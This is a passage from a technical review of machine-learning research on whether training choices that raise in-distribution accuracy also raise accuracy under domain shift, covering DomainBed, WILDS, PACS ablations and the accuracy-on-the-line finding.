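# Do the factors that improve in-distribution accuracy also improve accuracy under domain shift?

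## The question and how it is measured

A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a species name to a photograph. Developers usually test it on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Accuracy on these examples is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In use, the classifier often receives data that differ from the training data, such as images from another hospital or camera, or drawings in another style. This change in where or how the data arose is called a domain shift, and accuracy on the new data, with the same set of labels, is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Researchers know many ways to raise ID accuracy, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether these also raise OOD accuracy, and by how much.

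In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured both figures on wildlife photographs from camera traps, which fire when something warm or moving passes. Ecologists leave these cameras at fixed spots for months, so the background in each camera's pictures barely changes. The researchers trained a network on photographs from ten spots in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in photographs taken at the same spots on other days, and 41.04% in photographs from nine new spots. ID accuracy was therefore about 81% and OOD accuracy about 59%. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the loss.

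In the same experiment, cropping each photograph to the animal reduced the error rates on the two tests to 8.14% and 19.56%. Whether this made the classifier more robust depends on the measure used. The gap between the error rates halved, from 22 percentage points to 11, but their ratio rose from 2.2 to 2.4.

### Training a classifier

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise its average loss on the training examples. The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. If the examples come from several domains, ERM pools them and ignores which domain each came from. The network consists of a backbone, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a small final classifier, which turns the features into a label.

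Researchers usually pre-train a backbone on a large general dataset, often ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on the task at hand. Data augmentation randomly changes the training images in ways that should not affect the label, such as cropping, flipping or shifting the colours.

An optimiser uses the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) to update the network's parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and takes a step in the opposite direction, with one step size for all parameters. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's step by its past gradients. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) classifies SGD with momentum, which carries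 over part of the previous step, as non-adaptive.

By convention, "in-distribution" refers to the distribution of the task's training data, regardless of the pre-training data. If a network is pre-trained on photographs from ImageNet and then trained on cartoons, researchers still call a test on photographs OOD.

### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from DomainBed, a testbed that *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced to compare training methods under equal conditions. Domain generalisation means training on several domains and testing on another that was left out of training. DomainBed leaves out each domain in turn, trains a network on the rest, and averages the accuracies on the left-out domains. The table lists the five photographic and drawn datasets, with the OOD accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained on each using plain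 ERM and a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer backbone.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7% |
| VLCS | four separate photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife photographs from four camera locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2% |
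| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2% |

TerraIncognita uses photographs from the camera-trap collection of Beery and colleagues, and *WildIng* (2026), on recognising animals across regions, still reports results on that collection. The averages combine widely different accuracies. On PACS, ERM reached 97.8% with photographs held out and only 77.9% with cartoons held out, roughly as expected from a backbone pre-trained on photographs. DomainBed also contains synthetic sets of handwritten digits. In one of them, Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit is a deliberate spurious feature that predicts the label in training, but its relationship to the label is reversed in one of the test domains.

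Experimenters train many models with different settings, such as the step size, and then have to pick one. Training-domain selection picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Oracle selection uses held-out data from the test domain instead, which a real user could not do. Training-domain selection works well only if the models rank in roughly the same order by ID accuracy as by OOD accuracy. For ERM on TerraIncognita, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 47.2% with training-domain selection and 52.7% with oracle selection, so the best model on familiar cameras was often not the best on a new one. On OfficeHome, the two rules gave almost the same result.

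The other large source of evidence is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), ten datasets adapted from real applications. All figures below are for ERM.

| Dataset | Task | What shifts | Score | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in camera-trap photographs | camera | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in patches of tissue | hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
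| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells under a microscope | laboratory batch | accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | laboratory-test results of molecules | molecular scaffold | average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | finding wheat heads in field photographs | country | accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | toxicity of online comments | demographic group mentioned | worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
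| FMoW | land use in satellite images | year and region | worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | wealth of an area from satellite images | country | correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | star rating of product reviews | reviewer | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | next token in computer code | code repository | accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 score over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. For CivilComments and Amazon, the ID column gives the average over all the data. The OOD column gives the score for the lowest-scoring group in CivilComments and for reviewers with some of the lowest scores in Amazon. Performance drops on every dataset partly because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where the shift substantially lowered performance and left out several where it did not.

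They also point out that accuracy can drop for reasons other than the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count, even one trained on that region. To separate the two effects, they trained some ID models on data that included part of the new domain, then tested them on that domain. Most experiments in later sections use a simpler comparison, measuring ID accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The size of the gap between ID and OOD accuracy is then hard to interpret on its own, and it is more informative to look at how OOD accuracy changes with ID accuracy.

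### The probit scale and effective robustness

Researchers plot each model as a dot, with in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the vertical. For some shifts, the dots from very different models fall close to one line, a finding known as accuracy on the line. The trend is straighter when the axes are rescaled, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit scale for this.

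The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, as given by the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The probit has no upper limit, so it spreads out accuracies near 100%, where each further percentage point is hard to gain.

Suppose the trend for some shift is

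probit(OOD) = 0.8 × probit(ID) − 0.2.

A straight line on the probit scale is a curve in ordinary percentages, so the OOD gain that comes with five points of ID accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.83, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of about 79.5%. The same steps take 95% ID accuracy to about 86.8% OOD accuracy, a gain of about seven points. Between 60% and 65% ID accuracy, the OOD gain is only about four points.

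The line supplies the missing yardstick. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f)),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts from the ID accuracy. (They fitted the trend on the closely related logit scale.) A model with 90% ID and 84% OOD accuracy on the example line has an effective robustness of 84 − 79.5, or about 4.5 points.

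Taori and colleagues motivate the definition with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on OOD accuracy, but the first looks far better on the drop from ID to OOD, which is 5 points rather than 14. On the example line, the first model is 6.8 points above the predicted OOD accuracy and the second is 3.5 points below it.

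A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy falls on both distributions. Miller and colleagues note that this happens when some answers from a model on the line are replaced with random guesses. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the model at 95% ID and 86.8% OOD accuracy guesses on about 6% of inputs. Its ID accuracy falls to 90% and its OOD accuracy to about 82.3%, yet it now lies 2.7 points above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. A useful intervention should improve both effective and relative robustness.

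### Three readings of the claim

The claim that the same factors govern ID and OOD accuracy can mean three things. Suppose a better backbone raises the earlier model's ID accuracy from 90% to 95%. Its OOD accuracy was 79.5% before the change.

On the direction reading, changes that raise ID accuracy usually raise OOD accuracy too. A rise in OOD accuracy from 79.5% to 81% would be enough to count. Practitioners rely on this modest claim when they choose a model by its ID score.

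Under the line reading, OOD accuracy should reach the 86.8% that the trend predicts, so 81% would count as a failure by almost six points. Miller and colleagues conjecture a version of this for particular shifts, in which every model trained by ERM on the ID data alone lies within one percentage point of the curve. Training-set size is an example of a factor that follows the line. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), training on a smaller random sample of the same data lowers accuracy on several common shifts but does not change effective robustness.

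The nothing-else reading is stronger still. It holds that no change raises OOD accuracy while ID accuracy stays fixed, so improving ID accuracy is the only way to improve OOD accuracy. One solid example of a model with 90% ID accuracy and 84% OOD accuracy would refute it. So would two optimisers that tie on ID accuracy but differ on OOD accuracy, since switching to the better one would raise OOD accuracy without changing ID accuracy. The random-guessing trick also technically violates this reading, so the reading has to be limited to models that someone might want to use. In 2021, Miller and colleagues left open whether it is correct.

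People often treat evidence for a weaker reading as evidence for a stronger one. A set of models whose ID accuracy ranges from 30% to 95% can show a very high correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, even if models with the same ID accuracy differ by several points in OOD accuracy. The correlation supports the direction reading, but those differences, if they exceed sampling noise, are evidence against the nothing-else reading. The line reading may also hold for one factor, such as augmentation, and fail for another, such as pre-training data.

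### Why classical theory leaves the question open

The standard theory of learning under domain shift goes back to work that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set out in full. It bounds how much worse a classifier can do on the new domain. In the earliest form, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates, the error on the new domain is at most the sum of

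1. the error on the old domain,
2. a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and
3. a term for how far the correct labels themselves differ between the domains.

Miller and colleagues compress results of this kind into one line:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d,

where d depends on the two distributions.

The distance in the early bound is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. For camera traps, the event "the photograph shows one of the ten familiar backgrounds" has probability 1 at the old locations and 0 at the new ones. The distance is therefore 2, and the upper bound on the error rate is 219%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Ben-David and colleagues therefore introduced a second distance, which considers only events where two classifiers of the kind in use disagree. It is never larger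 than the first, and for suitable classes of classifier it can be estimated from unlabelled samples. But it grows with the richness of the class, and it is large again for deep networks that can tell the locations apart.

Even a much tighter d would leave the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy largely open. The wildlife classifier lost 22 points, so any valid d for that shift is at least 0.22. If d is exactly 0.22, a model with 90% ID accuracy can have any OOD accuracy from 68% to 100%, and a model with 95% can have any from 73% to 100%. The guaranteed minimum rises with ID accuracy, but the inequality still allows the better ID model to be worse at new locations, contrary to the direction reading. It also allows both models to fall exactly on a line, or two models with 90% ID accuracy to differ by 32 points on the new cameras.

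The bound also has no term for most of the factors in question. The distance d depends on the data and, in the refined version, on the class of functions that the network can represent. For example, d is the same whether a given network is trained with Adam or SGD.

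## The PACS experiments that stated the claim

Evidence about factors such as the optimiser therefore has to come from training and testing networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this in 2020, when researchers had already published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation. Most of these extend ERM to push the network towards features common to all the training domains. For instance, CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the backbone to make that prediction fail.

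Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain ERM with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets, giving each the same backbones, augmentation and tuning budget. They tried 20 random settings for every combination of algorithm and left-out domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. With training-domain selection, ERM averaged 67.0% OOD accuracy, and the specialised algorithms' averages ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%, with CORAL the highest. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point under the other selection rules either.

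Their ERM also beat the best published results they could find, by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on OfficeHome. They suspected that the larger backbone, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and suggested that standard techniques for ID generalisation are "very effective" for OOD generalisation too. This is an early form of the claim, but they changed all three together and did not measure their separate effects. They also acknowledged that specialised algorithms might gain from the same techniques.

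### Six backbones, three recipes

In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the factors. They claimed that optimisation, augmentation and backbone choice drive domain generalisation just as they drive ID generalisation. For backbones, they made the stronger claim that robustness is proportional to ID generalisation.

They trained six ImageNet-pre-trained backbones with ERM on three of the four PACS domains and tested them on the fourth, leaving out each domain in turn. They did this with Adam, with SGD, and with SGD plus DomainBed's augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey). Each result is a mean over five runs, with oracle selection. The table averages their results over the four domains, and its last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from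 adding augmentation to SGD.

| Backbone | Adam | SGD | SGD with augmentation | Change on photographs | Change on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.4% | 71.1% | 73.3% | −0.6 | +8.8 |
| VGG-19 | 72.5% | 78.2% | 79.2% | −4.1 | +4.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.1% | 78.9% | 79.5% | −0.6 | +5.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 79.8% | 80.3% | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.3% | 79.1% | 80.4% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
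| Inception-ResNet | 77.7% | 86.5% | 89.0% | −1.1 | +6.0 |

SGD beat Adam on every backbone, by roughly four to nine points. For Inception-ResNet, Sivaprasad and colleagues compare 77.69% with Adam to 89.00% with SGD, but the SGD figure seems to include augmentation, which they describe as a further step tried only with SGD. Without augmentation, SGD reached 86.53%, so the optimiser probably accounts for 8.8 of the 11.3 points.

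Even that may overstate the difference. When they gave Adam the same step size as SGD, its accuracy fell to 48.44%, so the comparison depends heavily on the step size chosen for each optimiser. DomainBed uses Adam by default, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% on PACS with a ResNet-50 under a stricter selection rule. The ResNet-50 here reached 74.1% with Adam and 80.3% with the best recipe. Adam can evidently do much better on PACS than it did in these runs, and larger comparisons with a separate hyperparameter search for each optimiser are needed to tell whether any gap remains.

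The gain from augmentation is smaller and varies widely by domain. With Inception-ResNet, average accuracy rose from 86.53% to 89.00%. Sketch accuracy rose from 81.36% to 87.35%, while photograph accuracy fell from 96.12% to 95.06%. Sketch accuracy rose on all six backbones, and photograph accuracy fell on five. Excluding sketches, average accuracy fell or barely changed on four of the six backbones.

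Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured images learns to rely less on colour. A network that ignores colour should lose little accuracy on sketches, which have almost none, but colour is often a useful clue in photographs. If this is right, the benefit of the augmentation depends on the test domain, and a four-domain average partly reflects the choice of domains.

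### How far the inference reaches

The ablation's main weakness is that Sivaprasad and colleagues measured accuracy only on the left-out domains, not ID. For ID accuracy, they relied on earlier work on optimisers, common practice for augmentation, and ImageNet results for backbones. The experiment therefore supports, at best, the direction reading of the claim, and it cannot test the line or nothing-else readings.

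The argument about backbones is also weak. VGG-19, both ResNets and DenseNet-121 are within 1.3 points of each other with augmentation. The trend therefore depends mostly on AlexNet at the bottom and Inception-ResNet at the top, which differ in far more than their ImageNet accuracy.

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test by keeping the architecture fixed. They started a ResNet-50 from several sets of ImageNet weights and averaged OOD accuracy over the five photographic and drawn DomainBed datasets. The standard weights, with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, led to 66.6% OOD accuracy. Weights from a recipe tuned heavily for ImageNet had 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet but led to only 62.3% OOD accuracy. A third set, trained with AugMix augmentation, had 79.0% on ImageNet and led to the best OOD accuracy, 68.4%. So ImageNet rank is a poor guide to OOD accuracy, at least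 among good ResNet-50s. The weights could have ranked differently on held-out data from the training domains, so this result doesn't refute a link between ID and OOD accuracy.

Choosing the model by its test-domain accuracy, known as oracle selection, also matters. In an appendix, Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the Inception-ResNet model chosen this way with the one that training-domain selection would have chosen. They also recorded the worst model found after the training loss had levelled off.

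| Left-out domain | Worst after levelling off | Training-domain selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.0% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Art | 78.7% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Cartoons | 81.1% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Sketches | 65.0% | 83.2% | 85.1% |

The realistic rule lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on average, nearly as much as augmentation added. Accuracy on sketches varied by 20 points among models that had all finished fitting the training data. If their ID accuracies were also about equal, which is likely but not reported, this variation is evidence against the nothing-else reading.

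Sivaprasad and colleagues then compared their best recipe with published results for specialised algorithms. Over six datasets, ERM with Inception-ResNet averaged 76.10%, against 73.47% for the best rival, CORAL. This comparison is unfair to the rivals because their figures come from other networks, mainly DomainBed's ResNet-50. For eight of the ten rivals, the PACS figure is also identical to the one Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with a third selection rule, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. That rule withholds each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains, and it usually gave lower scores on PACS. CORAL is listed at 83.6%, though it had reached 86.0% with training-domain selection and 86.9% with the oracle selection that Sivaprasad and colleagues used for their own model.

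They addressed the objection about networks in another appendix, where they trained ten specialised algorithms on the same Inception-ResNet backbone and tested them on five datasets. ERM averaged 82.7%, and the next-best method, DANN, averaged 81.8%. On PACS, several methods practically tied with ERM, while one scored 76.4%. This agrees with DomainBed and is good evidence that the specialised algorithms of the time added nothing to a strong ERM baseline. It is weaker evidence for the positive half of the claim, since a tie between methods doesn't show which parts of their shared training recipe matter.

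### The giraffe experiment

To explain why ERM does so well without any special treatment of domains, Sivaprasad and colleagues proposed that a network first learns the simplest features that separate the classes in its training data. In one domain, such a feature may be a shortcut, such as a background that gives away the label. If another domain lacks that shortcut, training on both favors features that work in both.

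A network trained on handwritten digits with a different shade of grey behind each digit got 16.4% on plain digits, where guessing gives about 10%. Training with a different texture behind each digit gave 14.8%. Training on both sets together raised accuracy to 24%, which is still poor. On PACS, accuracy on the left-out domain rose as training domains were added one at a time, with the number of training images held constant.

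They also measured how far the training images lay from the test images, using the Fréchet Inception distance. This involves passing both sets through a network pre-trained on ImageNet and treating each set of features as a multivariate normal distribution. The distance d between the two distributions is given by

d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where m₁ and m₂ are the means, C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each added domain brought the training data closer to the test data, and accuracy rose as the distance fell. Sivaprasad and colleagues concluded that in ordinary domain generalisation the distance fully explains the accuracy.

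They then constructed a case where moving the training data closer to the test data lowered accuracy. A network trained on art paintings of all seven PACS classes classified 61.67% of sketches correctly. For a second network, they replaced the painted giraffes with sketched giraffes and left the other six classes as paintings. This reduced the Fréchet distance between the training and test data from 147.50 to 95.96, but accuracy on sketches fell to 13% because the network labelled every sketch a giraffe.

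In the second training set, "if it is a sketch, it is a giraffe" is a perfect rule, and much easier to learn than the shape of a giraffe. Drawing style is therefore a spurious feature. The Fréchet distance doesn't detect this because it compares the images as a whole, without their labels. ID accuracy probably wouldn't reveal it either, because held-out data from the same mixture would contain sketched giraffes and paintings of everything else, so the rule would still hold.

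The effect weakened as more classes came from the sketch domain. Accuracy on sketches was 55.7% with elephants added, then 73.9% with dogs, 75.8% with guitars, 96.0% with horses and 96.5% with houses. Some of this recovery is trivial, because at each step the network had already seen sketches of more of the test classes. But the style also became less useful for telling the classes apart.

A newer experiment found a milder version of the problem in CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs plus several kinds of drawing, then tested them on sketches of classes that had not appeared as sketches in training. Models trained without any sketches from the test collection scored 30.1%. Adding sketches of some other classes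 lowered this to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to predict one of the sketched classes for any sketch. To check, they instead added sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers in the test, so this bias could not cause errors. Accuracy rose to 36.9%. Training on sketches can therefore help a good deal with classes not seen as sketches, provided that the models do not associate the style with a wrong answer.

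### A benchmark built on the same problem

Sivaprasad and colleagues turned the giraffe experiment into a benchmark. For each class, they pick one domain at random and hold out the class's images in that domain for testing. The network might see guitars in every style except sketches, and horses in every style except cartoons. PACS has four domains and seven classes, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible splits. The network sees every domain in training, yet ERM with Inception-ResNet got 79.6% on PACS, compared with 89.1% when a whole domain was missing. The two tests use different images, so the size of this drop means little, but ERM's accuracy varied only from 78.8% to 79.6% across the five splits they tried.

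In this setting the domain carries information about the label. If no training sketch shows a guitar, a network can learn that sketches are never guitars. Methods that remove information about the domain therefore have something to fix, and two of them did help:

- Gradient reversal adds a branch that predicts the domain, then trains the backbone to make this branch fail. It averaged 69.64% over six datasets, against 67.21% for ERM.
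- Iterative domain feature masking, their own method, finds the third of the final features that most affect the domain prediction and sets them to zero before the network predicts the class. It averaged 70.92%.

Most of the gain came from PACS, VLCS and Colored MNIST. On PACS, gradient reversal gained 6.6 points over ERM and masking gained 9.2, but on DomainNet neither gained much more than a point. Most of the other specialised algorithms did worse than ERM. All comparisons between methods use one split per dataset, so the exact margins are uncertain.

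The contrast for gradient reversal is still informative, because with the same backbone it scored 2.7 points below ERM on PACS when a whole domain was missing. So whether a specialised method beats ERM depends partly on how domains and classes overlap in the training data, and the standard benchmarks test only one arrangement, with every class present in every training domain.

### Retests from 2023 to 2026

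Teterwak and colleagues' results supported the finding that good ordinary training beats special algorithms. Their method, ERM++, is plain ERM with more of the training procedure tuned. It sets the length of training automatically, retrains on the validation data once the settings are fixed, starts from better weights, and averages the network's parameters during training. With a ResNet-50, this raised mean OOD accuracy on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%, without using the test domain for selection. Parameter averaging mattered most, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points.

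Special methods added much less to this stronger baseline. DiWA, which averages the parameters of many separately trained networks, improved the old ERM by 3.8 points but ERM++ by only 0.4. With a vision transformer, a newer type of backbone, ERM++ reached 78.6% against 61.1% for ERM, though better pre-training accounts for part of the gap. Like the PACS ablation, these comparisons show which techniques raise OOD accuracy, but not whether ID accuracy rises with it.

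The largest retest used data from phone motion sensors instead of images. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments in which networks inferred whether a phone's owner was walking, sitting or climbing stairs. The new domain was either another dataset or another position of the phone on the body. They compared ERM with twelve alternative training objectives on four networks, and none of the alternatives was significantly better on average. ERM++ came closest when the dataset changed, with a gain of 0.8 points that could be chance.

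Combinations did better. ERM++ with a module that adapts the network's filters to each input gained 2.9 points over plain ERM across datasets. Adding self-supervised pre-training, which uses no activity labels, gained 4.9 points across body positions. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 260 combinations, ranked by accuracy on the test domains. Napoli and Borin also found that selection on the training domains lost much of the benefit. For pipelines that changed the objective, the pre-training and the architecture together, this selection achieved about 53% of the gain available to an oracle across datasets and 26% across positions.

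For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as recognising actions from video and sound. They describe the gains of specialised methods over ERM as marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, better than it fits diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method won everywhere, and the one that did best on kitchen videos with sound, five points above ERM, came last on motor faults. A practitioner could gain a lot from the right method on these tasks, but has no reliable way to identify it in advance.

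Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) present the clearest challenge in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. They first confirmed the older pattern. On strong backbones, several earlier methods did little better than a linear probe, which trains only the final classifier on fixed features, and some did worse. With a CLIP backbone, the probe averaged 75.7% on five DomainBed datasets, while MIRO, which keeps the features close to the pre-trained ones, averaged 73.7%.

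Their own method gives each class a fixed target, the CLIP text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the backbone to map all images of that class close to it. With a ResNet-50, it reached 96.9% on PACS, against 89.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison, and averaged 75.4% over the five datasets, against 68.3%. With CLIP, it averaged 86.3%. Language explains only part of the gain, since fixed random targets still gave 95.5% on PACS with the ResNet-50, though they did much worse on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

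Lyou and colleagues warn that pre-training may have exposed some backbones to images like those in the benchmarks. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), for example, the strongest method scored 98.1% on PACS images that matched the pre-training well and 87.8% on the rest. Such exposure can inflate every score on a given backbone, but it does not easily explain a seven-point difference between two methods that start from the same ImageNet weights. Lyou and colleagues set the weights of their loss terms using PACS and ResNet-50, which may have inflated their result for that combination, but they kept those loss weights for every other dataset and backbone, and the average gains remained large. The rule that specialised methods add nothing to well-tuned ERM fairly summarised the algorithms of 2020 and 2021, but some specialised methods are now exceptions.

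## Three thousand models and a straight line

The PACS experiments recorded only OOD accuracy, so they could not show how it changes with ID accuracy. The straight line between the two first appeared in a study of overfitting to test sets. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade, and some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of each test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

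CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour images in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships. The team drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and two team members labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, where the original images came from, and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each class.

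Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the models stayed in almost the same order, and two straight lines summarised the results:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

If developers had mainly been fitting the old test images, the later models should have gained less on fresh images than on the old ones. Both slopes are above 1, so they gained more on the fresh ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models, despite the effort to match the originals. Small choices in how the images were selected had large effects. When the team kept only the photographs that crowd workers most consistently matched to the class, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original ImageNet score, rather than 11.8 points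 below it. The models fell on a straight line in that version too.

Taori and colleagues then collected 204 ImageNet models and tested them under 213 conditions. They fitted the line to 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness, and looked for other models above it. Robustness to artificial corruptions, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts.

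### The testbed and the fits

The results so far come from ImageNet and close copies of existing test sets. Miller and colleagues tested how much further the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on networks saved partway through training. The models included nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training images), random forests, logistic regression, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

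The table lists their main fits on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | OOD test | What shifts | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | second rebuilt test set, other labellers | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
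| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | images from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | artificial brightening | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | FMoW, later years | year and region of satellite images | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new textures | background in rendered scenes | 39 | 0.975 |
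| iWildCam, ImageNet pre-training | iWildCam, new cameras | camera | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, no pre-training | iWildCam, new cameras | camera | 63 | 0.536 |

The pattern also holds on YCB-Objects, where the task is to estimate an object's position and orientation rather than name what is in a picture. It extends beyond neural networks too. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels lies on the same line as a deep network, at a much lower accuracy.

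*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports both R² and the largest prediction error for 66 of the ImageNet models, whose ID accuracies range from 21% to 83%. A straight line fitted to the raw percentages has an R² of 0.988 but misses one model's ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 4.4 points. On the probit scale, R² rises to 0.998 and the largest error falls to about one point. At least among these models, ID accuracy leaves very little of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy for other factors to explain.

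The linear trend is much weaker for the wildlife photographs. Part of the scatter is probably measurement error, since macro F1 weights every species equally, including those with ten or fewer test images.

### Changing one factor at a time

To see whether any single factor moves models off the line, Miller and colleagues systematically varied the settings of three kinds of model, with low, medium and high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, these were ridge regression on pixels, a linear classifier on random image features, and a ResNet.

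- **Model size.** The ResNet had 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers, and the number of random features went from 1 to 16,384.
- **Regularisation.** This is a penalty on large parameters. Its strength varied over ten or more powers of ten in each kind of model.
- **Optimiser settings.** The ResNet's step size ranged from 0.00001 to 10 and its momentum from 0.33 to 0.99.
- **Training length.** They tested each ResNet after every one of 350 passes through the data.
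- **Training-set size.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images.

Many of these settings are poor choices, and the resulting accuracies vary enormously. But for CIFAR-10.2, the models stayed on the line fitted to the full testbed, with an R² of 0.99 in each test. Miller and colleagues got nearly the same result for CINIC-10, for artificial fog and for average accuracy on the satellite images. For accuracy in the worst region of the satellite data, R² was still above 0.91.

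These tests support the line reading as well as the direction reading. When the experimenters changed each factor themselves, OOD accuracy changed by the amount predicted from the change in ID accuracy.

The support is weaker for the claim that nothing besides in-distribution accuracy affects accuracy under shift. None of these factors lifted a model clearly above the line, but a factor outside the list might. The optimiser test, for example, varied the settings of an optimiser with momentum and did not compare Adam with SGD. On a test set of 2,000 images, an accuracy near 90% is also uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so a consistent advantage of half a point would be hard to detect. The testbed also contains exceptions, since pre-training on other data sometimes put models on a different line, and results on tissue slides from a new hospital followed no clear line.

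### Why there might be a line

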